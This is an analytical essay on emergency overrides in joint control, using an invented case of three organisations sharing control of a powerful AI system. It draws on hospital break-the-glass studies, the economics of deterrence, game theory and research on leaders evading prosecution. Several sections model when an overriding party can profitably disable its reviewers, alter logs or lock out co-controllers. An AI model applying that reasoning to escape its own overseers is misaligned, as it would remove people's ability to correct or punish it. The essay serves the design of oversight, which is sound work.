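# Emergency overrides that disable their own reviewers: the limits of after-the-fact accountability

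## What an accountable override is and what later review is meant to do

Joint control is an arrangement in which a system may act, or its controllers may change it, only with the consent of two or more parties, as with a cheque that needs two signatures. Many such arrangements contain an exception for emergencies. An override is a use of the system by fewer parties than the rule normally requires, which they justify by an emergency. It is accountable if they may act at once but must leave a record, submit to later review and accept punishment if the reviewers find abuse. Hospitals, cloud-computing platforms and constitutions all have versions of the accountable override. In each, review after the act replaces permission before it, so accountability depends heavily on whether the override leaves the reviewers able to judge it.

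An invented case will serve throughout. Three organisations, A, B and C, jointly control a powerful AI system. Any action by the system, and any change to it, needs the consent of two of them. Their agreement has one exception: in an emergency a single party may act alone for 72 hours, after which the two-party rule returns. At two in the morning A's engineers see an intruder copying the system out of the data centre, and nobody at B or C answers the phone. If everything works, this follows:

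1. Trigger: A decides that an emergency exists. The agreement defines the word, but at that hour A alone judges whether the definition fits.
2. Act: A cuts the data centre's outside connections and suspends the accounts that the intruder is using.
3. Log entry: the system records who acted, when, with which commands and on what stated ground, preferably in a tamper-evident log, where later alteration shows.
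4. Notice: B and C get an alert, ideally from the system itself and not from A.
5. Review: B and C, or a body that they have appointed, read the log, question A's staff and judge whether the emergency was real and the response in proportion.
6. Sanction or approval: the reviewers either endorse the override or impose a cost on whoever abused it, such as a fine, dismissal or the loss of the right to override.
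7. Remedy: someone reverses or repairs the harm, for instance by restoring the connections and compensating customers who lost service.

The last two stages are easy to confuse. Dismissing A's night manager does not help a customer whose service went down, and restoring the service does not penalize the manager.

Designers can tighten any of these stages. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, tighten the trigger for emergency access to medical records. A clinician in their scheme must submit measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen rather than simply declare an emergency. The software uses these to infer the patient's condition and which categories of record are relevant to it. An outside authority then signs a short-lived token naming the clinician, the patient and the permitted categories, and the system logs its use. Muslim and Grégoire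 have tried this only in simulation, on synthetic data. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, a design for AI agents that operate cloud infrastructure, keep human emergency access on a separate path with its own authentication and audit. They also treat local administrators as untrusted, because an administrator might attempt a malicious emergency override. The agreement between A, B and C needs the same suspicion, because A would make the same declaration whether sincere or scheming.

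### Why allow it at all

Under a strict consent rule, silence works as a veto. The intruder goes on copying while B and C sleep, because the rule that protects the three parties from one another also prevents any one of them from acting alone. Medicine has the same problem with patients who cannot consent. Muslim and Grégoire call strict enforcement of consent inadequate in emergencies, since delay can endanger the patient. Better drafting would not remove the problem. *Rumpole*, a model of emergency access to computer systems, starts from the observation that in a field like healthcare nobody can list every legitimate request in advance.

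People also tend to find ways around a rule that blocks them. In *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, the security writer Bruce Schneier points to a paper on file sharing, which argues that users who cannot share files through the official system will share them by other means, usually with less confidentiality and poorer records. If A's engineers had no lawful way to act alone, they might well keep a spare key in a drawer, so B and C are better off with an override they can see.

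The other argument is that a later reviewer knows more. An approver whom A wakes at two in the morning has A's description of events, a few minutes, and a long list of things that might go wrong. A reviewer the following week has the log and can find out whether there was an intruder. The computer scientist Butler Lampson built a talk around this contrast. In *Retroactive security (slides)*, he points out that later review deals with what happened and not with everything that might happen. But a reviewer who knows how the night ended may condemn a decision that was sensible on the evidence A had. Knowing more also helps only while the reviewer can still act on what she has learned.

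Some security engineers reject this arrangement entirely. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that accounts with standing emergency powers often contribute to the incidents they exist to fix, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used such an account. It proposes instead an emergency account that can only request temporary powers, which several people must approve while the security team receives an alert. This protects well against stolen accounts, but it partly restores the rule that A's override was meant to bypass. With a large enough pool of approvers, somebody is likely to be awake, so the proposal can resolve a deadlock caused by absence, but not one caused by B's refusal.

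### Breaking the glass in hospitals

The best-documented accountable override is emergency access to patient records, which hospitals call "break the glass" after the pane over a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual definition: a clinician may override the normal access controls in a true emergency but must justify doing so, and the override is logged automatically and reviewed later.

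*Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes how overrides worked at the São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law reserves genetic information for a defined group of specialists. From May 2009, anyone outside the group who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning that named the law and the possible consequences. To continue, the user had to choose a reason ("I belong to the authorised group", "I have urgency") or write one. The hospital kept the log in a separate database, and an override could trigger an alert to a responsible person, who might then investigate.

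Before the change, all 842 attempts by people outside the group had succeeded. Over the next three and a half years, they made 5,608 attempts. After reading the warning, they went ahead 3,071 times and gave up 2,537 times, or 45%. That is a large effect for a pop-up window, but nobody knows how many of the abandoned attempts were snooping. Some may have come from doctors who had a good reason but lost patience, and some users may have closed the browser and started again. The warning did not stop people from trying, and attempts rose from about 55 a month to 144, roughly in step with the number of genetic reports in the system.

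Hospitals suit the arrangement for reasons that have little to do with software. One override exposes one patient's record, which limits the harm, though it may still be grave for that patient. The clinician does not appoint the auditor and cannot dismiss her. The clinician also still works the next day for an employer who can discipline staff, and may face prosecution as well. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) point out in *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* that unlawful access to patient data is a felony in Germany and can bring a prison sentence.

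Other reviewers are outside the hospital's control. In Norway, patients can ask who has opened their records, and Helse Stavanger's *Copies of patient records log* explains how to apply. *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from the Swedish data protection authority IMY, requires every care provider to go through its access logs systematically. A hospital that fails to do this can face a sanction. IAPP's *Norwegian DPA issues NOK 750K fine over health data mishandling* reports that Norway's regulator fined Sykehuset Østfold 750,000 kroner after finding, among other failings, that it had not properly safeguarded or monitored certain patient logs.

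A trial at a large American academic medical center, reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), provides evidence that scrutiny changes behaviour. Over seven months in 2018, the monitoring system caught 444 staff opening records without permission, none of them in an emergency. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no notice. Four of the emailed staff (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the only difference in the meantime was that the emailed staff knew someone had noticed. The result calls for some caution because the trial covered one hospital, one author works for the company Protenus, and the paper calls the trial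 nonrandomized while describing the selection as random. But the gap is very wide, and it supports direct and early notice more than it supports heavy punishment.

When hospital review fails, it is mostly because there are too many overrides to check. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. The log was too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, for anyone to feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a figure from Norway, where staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. In Porto, one clinician selected "urgency" as the reason for 134 of 137 overrides, so an auditor could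 learn almost nothing from the stated reason.

The habit extends beyond records. Many wards keep medicines in automated cabinets, and a nurse in a hurry can take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. This is close to a two-party rule with an emergency exception. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes "habitual overriding" in cases that were not urgent.

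Software can reduce the number of accesses that people need to review. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre match each access to an ordinary reason for it, such as an appointment between that patient and that doctor. Patients can see the list and ask the hospital's compliance office to investigate anything odd. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reports that such explanations can account for more than 94% of accesses. Stark and colleagues sorted over 60,000 accesses at a German university hospital into plausible and questionable ones, so that the data protection officer could stop checking random samples. Both methods depend on legitimate use being common and leaving traces elsewhere in the hospital's systems. A, B and C might see one override in five years, so they would have no such pattern to compare it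 with.

Later review cannot restore a patient's privacy. Stark and colleagues, referring to disclosure to employers and insurers, describe the damage from misused health data as "non-revertible". A hospital can dismiss the clinician and pay the patient, but it cannot make a neighbour forget a diagnosis.

### Deterring, repairing, learning

Later review has three jobs: to give users a strong incentive to follow policy, to help patients obtain redress from people who abuse their access, and to help an organisation refine its policy. The hospital does some of these better than others. A draft standard on audit trails for health records from ISO, the international standards body, mentions all three uses of logs. In emergencies, which no policy fully anticipates, the draft treats log analysis as the primary means of access control.

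Deterrence works on the person who is about to act. It needs a reviewer who will find out, a sanction that will hurt, and an actor who expects both. Repair is for the victim. It needs either an act that someone can reverse within the undo window, the time during which the effects are still reversible, or a loss that money can compensate. Learning is for the next emergency, and it needs much less: a usable record and somebody with the authority to change the rule.

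The Porto case shows how much a hospital can learn from an override log even when no one is caught. After the change, 91% of attempts to open genetic reports came from outside the authorised group. Among the clinicians who wrote their own justification, just over half said they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the hospital should review the access policy, and they ask whether the law fits the way care works. The hospital had probably defined the authorised group too narrowly and so recorded thousands of routine accesses as emergencies. Rostad and Edsberg likewise saw the informative reasons as a starting point for meeting clinicians' needs without relying on exceptions.

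Lampson made the general case for relying on review in the abstract of *Retroactive Security* (2013), where he argues that security in the real world is mainly retroactive. His example of a sanction is that burglars stay out of his house because they fear jail. His example of a remedy is that the financial system is secure mainly because it can reverse almost any transaction. He has no need to mention that the police still exist after a break-in and the bank still exists after a fraudulent transfer, but both examples depend on this.

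The claim to test is that review deters misuse of an override only if the reviewers keep their power and someone can undo the act. The hospital evidence casts doubt on the second condition. Nobody can undo a privacy breach, yet staff who learned that the hospital had noticed them nearly all stopped. A sanction seems able to deter misuse without a remedy when the harm is small enough to tolerate occasionally and the offender can still be punished. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) proposes a similar limit, relaxing only the lesser prohibitions and always enforcing the core ones that prevent disaster.

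Testing an arrangement can partly show whether it meets the conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers operating AI systems that write software, recommends using a real action to test whether the person in each role that an organisation calls accountable can stop the action, inspect the evidence and reverse the result. The tester also records the point after which intervention no longer works. A hospital can no longer protect a patient's privacy once a clinician has read the page, although it can still dismiss the clinician for as long as she works there. B and C would have to find the point after which intervention fails for everything that A could do with the system in 72 hours.

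## When the prospect of punishment deters, and when it cannot

Economists treat the decision to break a rule like most other decisions, as a comparison of costs and benefits. The standard source is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. On this account, offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits.

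Whether the prospect of punishment deters an offender depends on his gain from the abuse (G), the probability that he is punished (p), and the sanction (S). Assume that he is indifferent to risk, so he values a one-in-ten chance of 100 at exactly 10, and that he keeps the gain even if he is caught. He then expects to lose pS, and is deterred when pS is greater than G. Suppose that A's night manager could declare a false emergency and copy a customer's files, which are worth 100 to him, and that reviewers would catch and punish him nine times in ten. Any sanction above about 111 should deter him.

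This calculation assumes that the offence itself does not change p. That is true of copying a customer's files, which leaves B and C as able to punish the manager as they were before, but other uses of the same 72 hours might reduce their ability to do so.

### When the override can disable the reviewers

An override is decisive if the reviewers can no longer impose a sanction after it. An attempt at one succeeds with probability q and then gives the manager V, which might be money or permanent control of the system. If it fails, he gets nothing, and the reviewers punish him with probability p, as before. He expects to gain qV and lose (1−q)pS, so to deter him, the sanction S must be at least V/p multiplied by q/(1−q), the odds of success.

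With p at 0.9 and V at 100, the sanction needed rises as follows:

| Success probability (q) | Expected gain | Chance of punishment | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.81 | about 12 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.45 | about 111 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.09 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.009 | 11,000 |

An attempt to disable the reviewers that is unlikely to succeed is easier to deter than the theft of the files, because a manager who fails gains nothing, while the thief has his 100 before anyone reviews him. At even odds of success, the manager's attempt requires the same sanction as the theft, 111. Above even odds, the required sanction rises steeply, because each increase in q raises the manager's expected gain and lowers the chance that anyone will be left to punish him.

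Better detection hardly helps to deter an attempt that is likely to succeed. At q = 0.9, if the reviewers caught every failed attempt instead of nine in ten, the sanction needed to deter would fall only from 1,000 to 900. Cutting q to 0.5, with detection still at nine in ten, would lower it to 111. B and C would therefore do better to spend their money on making themselves hard to disable than on investigators.

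Suppose that no sanction can exceed 200. Deterrence then ends where 100q equals 180(1−q), at a q of about 0.64. Doubling the ceiling to 400 raises that point only to about 0.78. Raising the prize V to 1,000, with the ceiling still at 200, lowers it to about 0.15. An arrangement that works well for modest prizes can therefore fail for a large one, even though the reviewers are just as diligent and the attempt is no more likely to succeed.

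### Why sanctions have a ceiling

If the reviewers announce a sanction of 11,000, the offender will count only the part they can actually take from him. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this for people who cause accidents and cannot pay for the harm. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything he has. In the paper's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant even if the expected harm outweighs the benefit, and may then spend too little on safety.

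How much this weakens deterrence depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was, while under a negligence rule he pays only if he took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes the liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

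In a hypothetical case, an accident would do 200 of harm, the injurer owns 100, and a precaution costing 5 would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents 8 of expected harm. Under strict liability it saves the injurer only 4 in expected payments, so he skips it. Under negligence he owes nothing if he takes the precaution, so it saves him the full 10 and he takes it. An agreement that punishes A for abuse, but not for an honest override that goes badly, works like the negligence rule and gets more deterrence from a limited sanction.

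Prison can punish people who have no money, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies. But a court can imprison A's manager, not A itself. The deterrent is also limited because Becker measures a sentence's cost to the offender by the earnings he forgoes and the value he puts on his lost freedom, and both are finite. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, in which case increasing the sanction S lowers the probability of punishment p.

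Very high sanctions also fall on honest users. If the reviewers wrongly condemn one honest override in twenty, a sanction of 1,000 means an honest manager faces an expected penalty of 50 each time he uses the override. He may prefer to let the intruder keep copying. The agreement would then bring back the paralysis that the override was meant to cure, and would do little to deter a schemer who expects to succeed.

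Shavell considers several ways around the ceiling. A law can extend liability to a richer party that controls the injurer, such as an employer or a parent company. This would help with a rogue night manager, but not if A's directors had ordered the abuse. A law can also require insurance, which works well if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and adjust the premium. If it cannot, a fully insured injurer has no financial reason to take care. Or a law can require participants to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out parties with few assets who ought to take part. If B were a university laboratory and A a large company, a requirement high enough to restrain A might exclude B.

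These measures all raise S, or bring in somebody else who can pay it, but they don't change q. The legal literature calls an injurer whom nobody catches a "disappearing defendant". In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize scholars for conflating this problem with insolvency and propose treating the two separately. The distinction matters here because a decisive override lets a rich, identifiable offender escape. Everyone may know what A did and what A owns, and still have no way to collect.

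### Regulating beforehand

In accident law, policymakers have long had to choose between requiring permission before an act and punishing it afterward. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that should decide the choice: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether he might never be sued, and what each method costs to administer.

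For ordinary overrides, knowledge and administrative effort mostly favour later review. A knows far more about the intruder than B and C do, and review takes little work if overrides are rare, since nobody has to do anything until one happens. A decisive override weakens the case for relying on later review, because the harm may exceed anything A could pay and A may never face the reviewers.

In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained in important ways. The same reasoning would let A cut network connections on its own authority but not replace the people who hold B's and C's votes. Whoever writes such a rule needs to know much less than someone judging an emergency, because they only have to recognise which commands would leave nobody able to judge the emergency afterwards. The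 drawback is that a real emergency may one day call for one of the prohibited commands.

### How punishment can supply the motive

So far the manager has had a clean record and wanted the prize. Suppose instead that he has already abused the override in some small way and has no desire for control, so V is zero. He faces a 0.9 probability of a sanction of 100, so his expected loss is 90. He could try to disable the reviewers, which would succeed with probability 0.2. If they cannot increase his sanction for trying, the attempt reduces his expected loss to 0.8 × 90, or 72, and is therefore worth 18 to him.

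In general, the attempt to disable the reviewers is worth qpS, where S is the sanction, so doubling the sanction from 100 to 200 doubles the incentive from 18 to 36. Because of this escalation effect, a punishment that discourages the first offence also gives the offender more reason to attack the people who would impose it.

Where possible, the remedy is to add a sanction T for the attempt itself, large enough that (1−q)(S+T) is at least S. Here, T must be at least 25. But S and T together cannot exceed the ceiling. With a ceiling of 200, the sanction for the original offence can be at most 160 if q is 0.2, and at most 100 if q is 0.5. Reviewers who use the maximum penalty for ordinary abuse cannot add a further penalty to deter an attack on themselves. Economists call this a loss of marginal deterrence, the deterrence that comes from punishing a worse offence more heavily than a lesser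 one.

The effect depends on the offender expecting to be caught. An attack on the reviewers is conspicuous, so someone with only a 30% chance of being found out would be foolish to attempt one. With S at 100, his expected punishment is 30 if he keeps quiet and 80 if he attacks, assuming a failed attack is sure to expose him. The danger comes later, when he learns that the reviewers have found him and p approaches 1.

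Becker shows that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those few more harshly. A 90% chance of losing 100 and a 9% chance of losing 1,000 deter the first offence equally well. But the harsher policy gives an offender who knows he has been found out more reason to disable the reviewers, because a 20% chance of success is worth 200 to him, compared with 20 under the milder policy. Frequent checks with modest penalties are therefore safer for the reviewers. They also fit the evidence from the American hospital where an email, without any punishment, stopped nearly all repeat snooping.

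### Leaders who have something to fear

Most of the evidence on whether people behave this way comes from heads of government. They can do more than most offenders to obstruct their judges, and the consequences of leaving office vary widely. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that exile, jail or death followed about 8% of regular exits from office and about 80% of irregular ones, such as coups.

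That gap gives most leaders a good reason to leave peacefully, but a leader who expects prosecution even after a lawful handover has less to lose by holding on. The figures do not prove that the manner of leaving causes the punishment, since leaders who made many enemies may be more likely both to fall in a coup and to be punished afterwards.

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares how often leaders fled abroad before and after 1998, separating those who had presided over mass atrocities from those who had not. In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for such crimes, and Britain became the first foreign state to arrest a former leader for international human rights crimes when it arrested Augusto Pinochet of Chile. Before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at virtually the same rate as other leaders.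 Since then they have been about six times less likely to do so.

The comparison is fairly persuasive because, although many things changed in world politics around that time, a rival explanation would have to account for why the change affected leaders with atrocities on their record and not others. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric, 2018), a summary for general readers, contrasts Uganda's Idi Amin, who settled into a villa in Saudi Arabia, with Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who clung to power.

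Goemans counts exile as a punishment, while Krcmaric treats it as an escape from something worse. For a dictator about to lose a war, it is probably both. Refusing exile also differs somewhat from disabling a court, because a leader who stays is beyond his judges' reach while he holds office, without necessarily attacking them.

Work on term limits comes closer to the escalation effect. In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, Baturo (2010) argues that whether presidents try to scrap their term limits or step down depends on what they stand to lose. Office is worth more where the public sector is large and corruption is common. A president who has profited from corruption may both hope to gain from removing the limit (the V of the earlier formula) and fear what will happen if it stays, and outsiders will find it hard to separate the two motives.

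Fear of punishment may also prolong wars. In a doctoral dissertation on civil wars, Prorok (2013) argues that leaders held responsible for a war are more likely to be punished if it goes badly. They therefore have a reason to extend a losing fight in the hope of a reversal. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. As in the worked example, a small chance of escape is worth taking when failure adds little to the punishment.

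Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) describes a study by Nalepa and Powell, whose model predicts that a dictator responsible for atrocities has almost no chance of resigning where the International Criminal Court is strong. The number of civilians killed by the domestic opposition barely affects this prediction.

Gilligan disputed the claim that prosecution keeps dictators in place, arguing in 2006 from a formal model that the Court would deter some atrocities without prolonging any dictator's rule. In his model, other states refuse asylum when they know the leader would surrender to the Court if refused, so the Court catches only people who would have left office anyway. The argument holds only if other states can shelter a leader without consequences for themselves. If powerful governments pressure the host, its promise of safety is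 less reliable, and a leader who doubts the promise may stay and fight.

Kim and Sikkink collected data on human rights prosecutions in countries moving towards democracy or peace, and found less repression where the prosecutions took place. This is good evidence that trials can protect people after a transition, but little evidence of how they affect a dictator who has not yet agreed to one. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joe Wright used the same data to study such dictators, comparing prosecutions in neighbouring countries with how long dictatorships survived (The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, 2011).

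*Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015) reports that personalist dictatorships, where one man holds power and institutions are weak, were less likely to become democracies when their neighbours prosecuted human rights abusers. Other dictatorships showed no such effect. The article's explanation is that rulers backed by a strong party or army can protect their interests after they give up power, while a personalist ruler has only his office to protect him. The finding is a correlation, and personalist regimes differ from others in many ways. Still, it is consistent with the idea that someone who expects a tolerable life after review has less reason to prevent the review.

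*Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) describes the wider evidence on prosecutions, amnesties and similar measures as mixed and open to contradictory readings. Krcmaric does not conclude that the trials were a mistake. A leader who knows that atrocities will cost him a safe exile has a reason not to commit them, but if he has already committed them, he has a reason to fight on. Krcmaric's later book, *The Justice Dilemma*, argues that international justice has both effects. The escalation effect predicts this, so a study of either effect alone will give a misleading picture of what a heavier sanction does.

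### Conscience, accomplices and misjudged odds

The calculation assumes a person who has no scruples, acts alone, knows the odds, and makes a single decision, with no future dealings with B and C at stake. Most of these assumptions make it too pessimistic.

Most people with emergency powers do not abuse them even when they could get away with it. Becker's full model allows for this with a catch-all term for everything apart from p and S that affects a person's choice, including his willingness to break the law. Becker also accepts that education might make people more law-abiding. In the formula, conscience counts against the offence even if the offender wins, so it can still deter him at a q of 0.99, where the sanction has become irrelevant. But B and C cannot inspect A's conscience, and they signed an agreement because they did not want to rely on it.

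Accomplices matter more for design. A leader who wants to shut a court needs soldiers to stand at the door, and A's manager may need colleagues to alter the log and lock out the other parties. If an otherwise certain plan requires three people who decide independently, and each would agree with a probability of 0.8, q falls from 1 to 0.51. Old friends would not decide independently, so this figure would not apply to them.

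An accomplice also weighs the sanction against his own reward, which is usually much smaller than the leader's. At even odds, it takes a sanction of 111 to deter a leader who would gain 100, but only 22 to deter a helper who would gain 20. Reviewers who cannot deter the leader may therefore still deter his staff. This protection weakens if the staff are already implicated, because they then have their own sanctions to escape. It disappears if one person can carry out the override alone, as when an engineer only has to type a command.

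Finally, people act on what they believe their odds are. Becker says his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. If a manager's real chance of success is 0.3 and he judges it correctly, a sanction of 48 is enough to deter him. If he thinks his chance is 0.7, deterring him takes a sanction of 259, so under a ceiling of 200 he will make the attempt and probably fail. He may wreck the system that all three parties depend on before he fails. Scholars of self-coups, in which a sitting leader moves illegally against the institutions that check him, can at least count past successes and failures, but A, B and C have no comparable record that anyone could use to correct an overly optimistic estimate.

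Mistaken beliefs about the reviewers can be as dangerous. An honest manager who thinks that B and C will condemn him whatever is in the log expects the same 90 as the guilty one, and has the same reason to try to get rid of them.

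## When no later round remains: the last-period problem

The deterrence formula treats an override as a single decision, but A, B and C expect to deal with one another for years, and that prospect can restrain A even if their agreement contains no fines. Suppose that A could gain 10 by abusing the override, and that B and C would then never trust A again. Their trust, or A's standing, is worth 2 to A in each round of dealings, say every year. A values a benefit next year at nine-tenths of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.9). Its future standing is then worth 1.8 for next year, 1.62 for the year after, and so on. The total is 18, which is more than the 10 A would gain from the abuse.

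Game theorists call this threat of permanent punishment the grim strategy, and it works only on a patient actor. With these numbers, restraint fails if A's discount factor is below about 0.83. In a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, cooperation earns 5 a round and a single betrayal earns 10, and the discount factor need only exceed 0.5. But punishment can also hurt the punisher, so B and C might overlook a first abuse if they need A's data centre. Under the folk theorem, a long relationship can also sustain almost any pattern besides cooperation, including permanent mistrust.

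With a decisive override, A loses its standing only if the attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, A's expected loss is 18(1−q), which is less than the gain of 10 once q exceeds about 0.44. This assumes that A keeps the 10 even if the attempt fails. If A gets the 10 only by succeeding, it does better to hold back until q reaches about 0.64.

### How a known ending undoes restraint

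The same reasoning leads to a stranger result when everyone knows which round is the last. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 with a game about an imaginary chain store, which Trockel (1986) describes in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. The store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens a shop, each earns 2 if the store shares the market peacefully and nothing if it starts a price war.

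In the twentieth town, no rivals are left to frighten, so the store will share the market and the rival, knowing this, will open. In the nineteenth, a price war would make sense only if it might scare off the twentieth rival, who is going to open anyway, so the store shares there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. Game theorists call this backward induction. Its conclusion conflicts with the seemingly obvious strategy of fighting the first few rivals to frighten the rest. If the store fought seven and the next nine stayed away, it would already have earned 45, more than the 40 it would get from sharing all 20 towns.

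An agreement with a fixed expiry date can unravel in the same way. With eight rounds left, A's standing is worth about 10.3, just enough to restrain it. With seven left, it is worth about 9.4, so A would abuse the override even if B and C meant to trust it until the last day. B and C can calculate this too, so they will withdraw their trust when seven rounds remain. A then has no standing to protect when eight remain, so it abuses the override then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the day they signed.

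Selten called the result a paradox because he did not expect sensible people to behave this way. Later economists found that a little doubt is enough to restore deterrence. If the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars, an ordinary store can profit by imitating one that does, and almost all the rivals stay out until near the end. In 1981, Rosenthal dropped the assumption of certainty in another way, by having players assign probabilities to everything that might happen later. By similar reasoning, if B and C think that A might be honest on principle, even a dishonest A has a reason to behave well for most of the agreement. Years of good conduct are therefore weak evidence of what A will do at the end.

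An uncertain end date can also stop the unravelling, but not if the game must end by a fixed date. Rasmusen distinguishes that case from a game that has the same chance of ending after every round. A fixed limit leaves less time with each round, so the induction still works. If the chance of ending is constant, the expected future stays the same however long the game has lasted. The chance must also be small. If the relationship has a 5% chance of ending each year, A's future standing is still worth 11.8, but at 10% it is worth only 8.5, and A will take the 10.

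The most reliable solution is a sanction that does not depend on future dealings. If A is certain to be fined 15 for abuse in the final round, it will behave in that round. B and C can then trust A until the end, so A has something to lose in the round before, and the induction never starts.

### Whether the relationship ends or the enforcer does

Neither a retiring official nor a successful usurper faces a next round, but the law can still punish the official. When only the relationship ends, someone outside it can still impose a penalty. A could leave a bond of 15 with a bank, which would return it only after the reviewers had cleared A's last year. An employer could make a manager's pension depend on the same review, and a prosecutor could charge him long after he left. The bond or pension must stay out of the offender's reach until the reviewers finish, which has been a practical problem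 for blockchains.

None of this works without a functioning enforcer. The bank releases or keeps the bond on the reviewers' instructions, so if A has replaced the reviewers, the bank will return A's money. A pension board or criminal court also needs people who can make decisions and have others carry them out. An override should therefore be called "decisive" only if it leaves no enforcer able to penalize A. If A locks B and C out of the system, but they can still sue and a court can still make A pay, the override was not decisive. It would be decisive if control of the system let A ignore the court.

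Everyone knows a contract's last day in advance, but whoever issues a decisive override chooses when the last round comes. The argument that an uncertain end date restrains A assumes that the end comes regardless of what the players do. That restraint disappears here, because A causes the ending and knows about it before anyone else.

Because A chooses the date, it can also wait for a good moment. Suppose q is 0.2 in nine years out of ten and 0.6 in the tenth, perhaps because B is replacing its security staff. The average is 0.24, below the 0.44 at which restraint fails, but A can attempt the override in the year when q is 0.6. B and C therefore need to keep q low even in their worst year, which is harder and probably more expensive than keeping the average low.

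### Officials in their last term

Term limits provide some of the best evidence on last periods, because some politicians know in advance that they cannot run again, while others in the same job can. They show only what happens when a politician's relationship with voters ends, since the courts and the police remain in place.

In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) compared US state governors between 1950 and 1986 who could stand for re-election with those barred by a term limit. Taxes and spending responded to the limit when the governor was a Democrat, and state income fell when the limit applied. But in a 2003 paper that extended the data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared, and they suspected that their analysis had left something out.

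Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, offer a convincing explanation. In the early years, most governors who could not run again were in states that allowed only one term. Many of those states later allowed two, so a growing share of last-term governors had already been re-elected and had more experience, and their greater competence hid the effect of the lost incentive.

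To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues looked at 14 states that made this change and compared first-term governors who could run again with those who could not. Under governors who could run again, taxes and spending were about 4 to 5% lower and annual economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average rate. Governors in a second and final term also did better than those limited to one term, by roughly similar amounts.

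The states that changed their rules were mostly in the South, and some may have done so because voters liked their current governor. The estimates held up, and some grew, when Alt and colleagues left out the governors in office at the time of the change. The outcome still doesn't directly measure abuse, because a governor who raises taxes may simply believe in higher taxes. Evidence on members of Congress who are retiring is weaker. In the studies that Alt and colleagues review, retiring members vote less often, but researchers disagree about whether they vote differently.

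A study of Brazilian mayors measures misconduct more directly. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses audit reports on local governments to estimate how much public money went missing. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not. The published estimate is smaller than the one in an earlier draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (2007), which found that the share misappropriated was 57% larger under mayors in their final term, equivalent to about 36% less under mayors who could run again. The comparison also has the same problem as the work on governors. Brazilian mayors may serve two consecutive terms, so those in their last term have already won re-election. If voters had removed the most corrupt mayors, the true effect of losing the incentive would be larger than 27%. If mayors get better at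 stealing with practice, it would be smaller.

Ferraz and Finan also found that the gap between the two groups of mayors was wider where the courts were less likely to punish corruption. This is what one would expect if an outside sanction can substitute for the next election. A mayor who may go to prison has a reason to behave even in his last term, but without a serious risk of prosecution, his incentive to behave depends much more on wanting another term.

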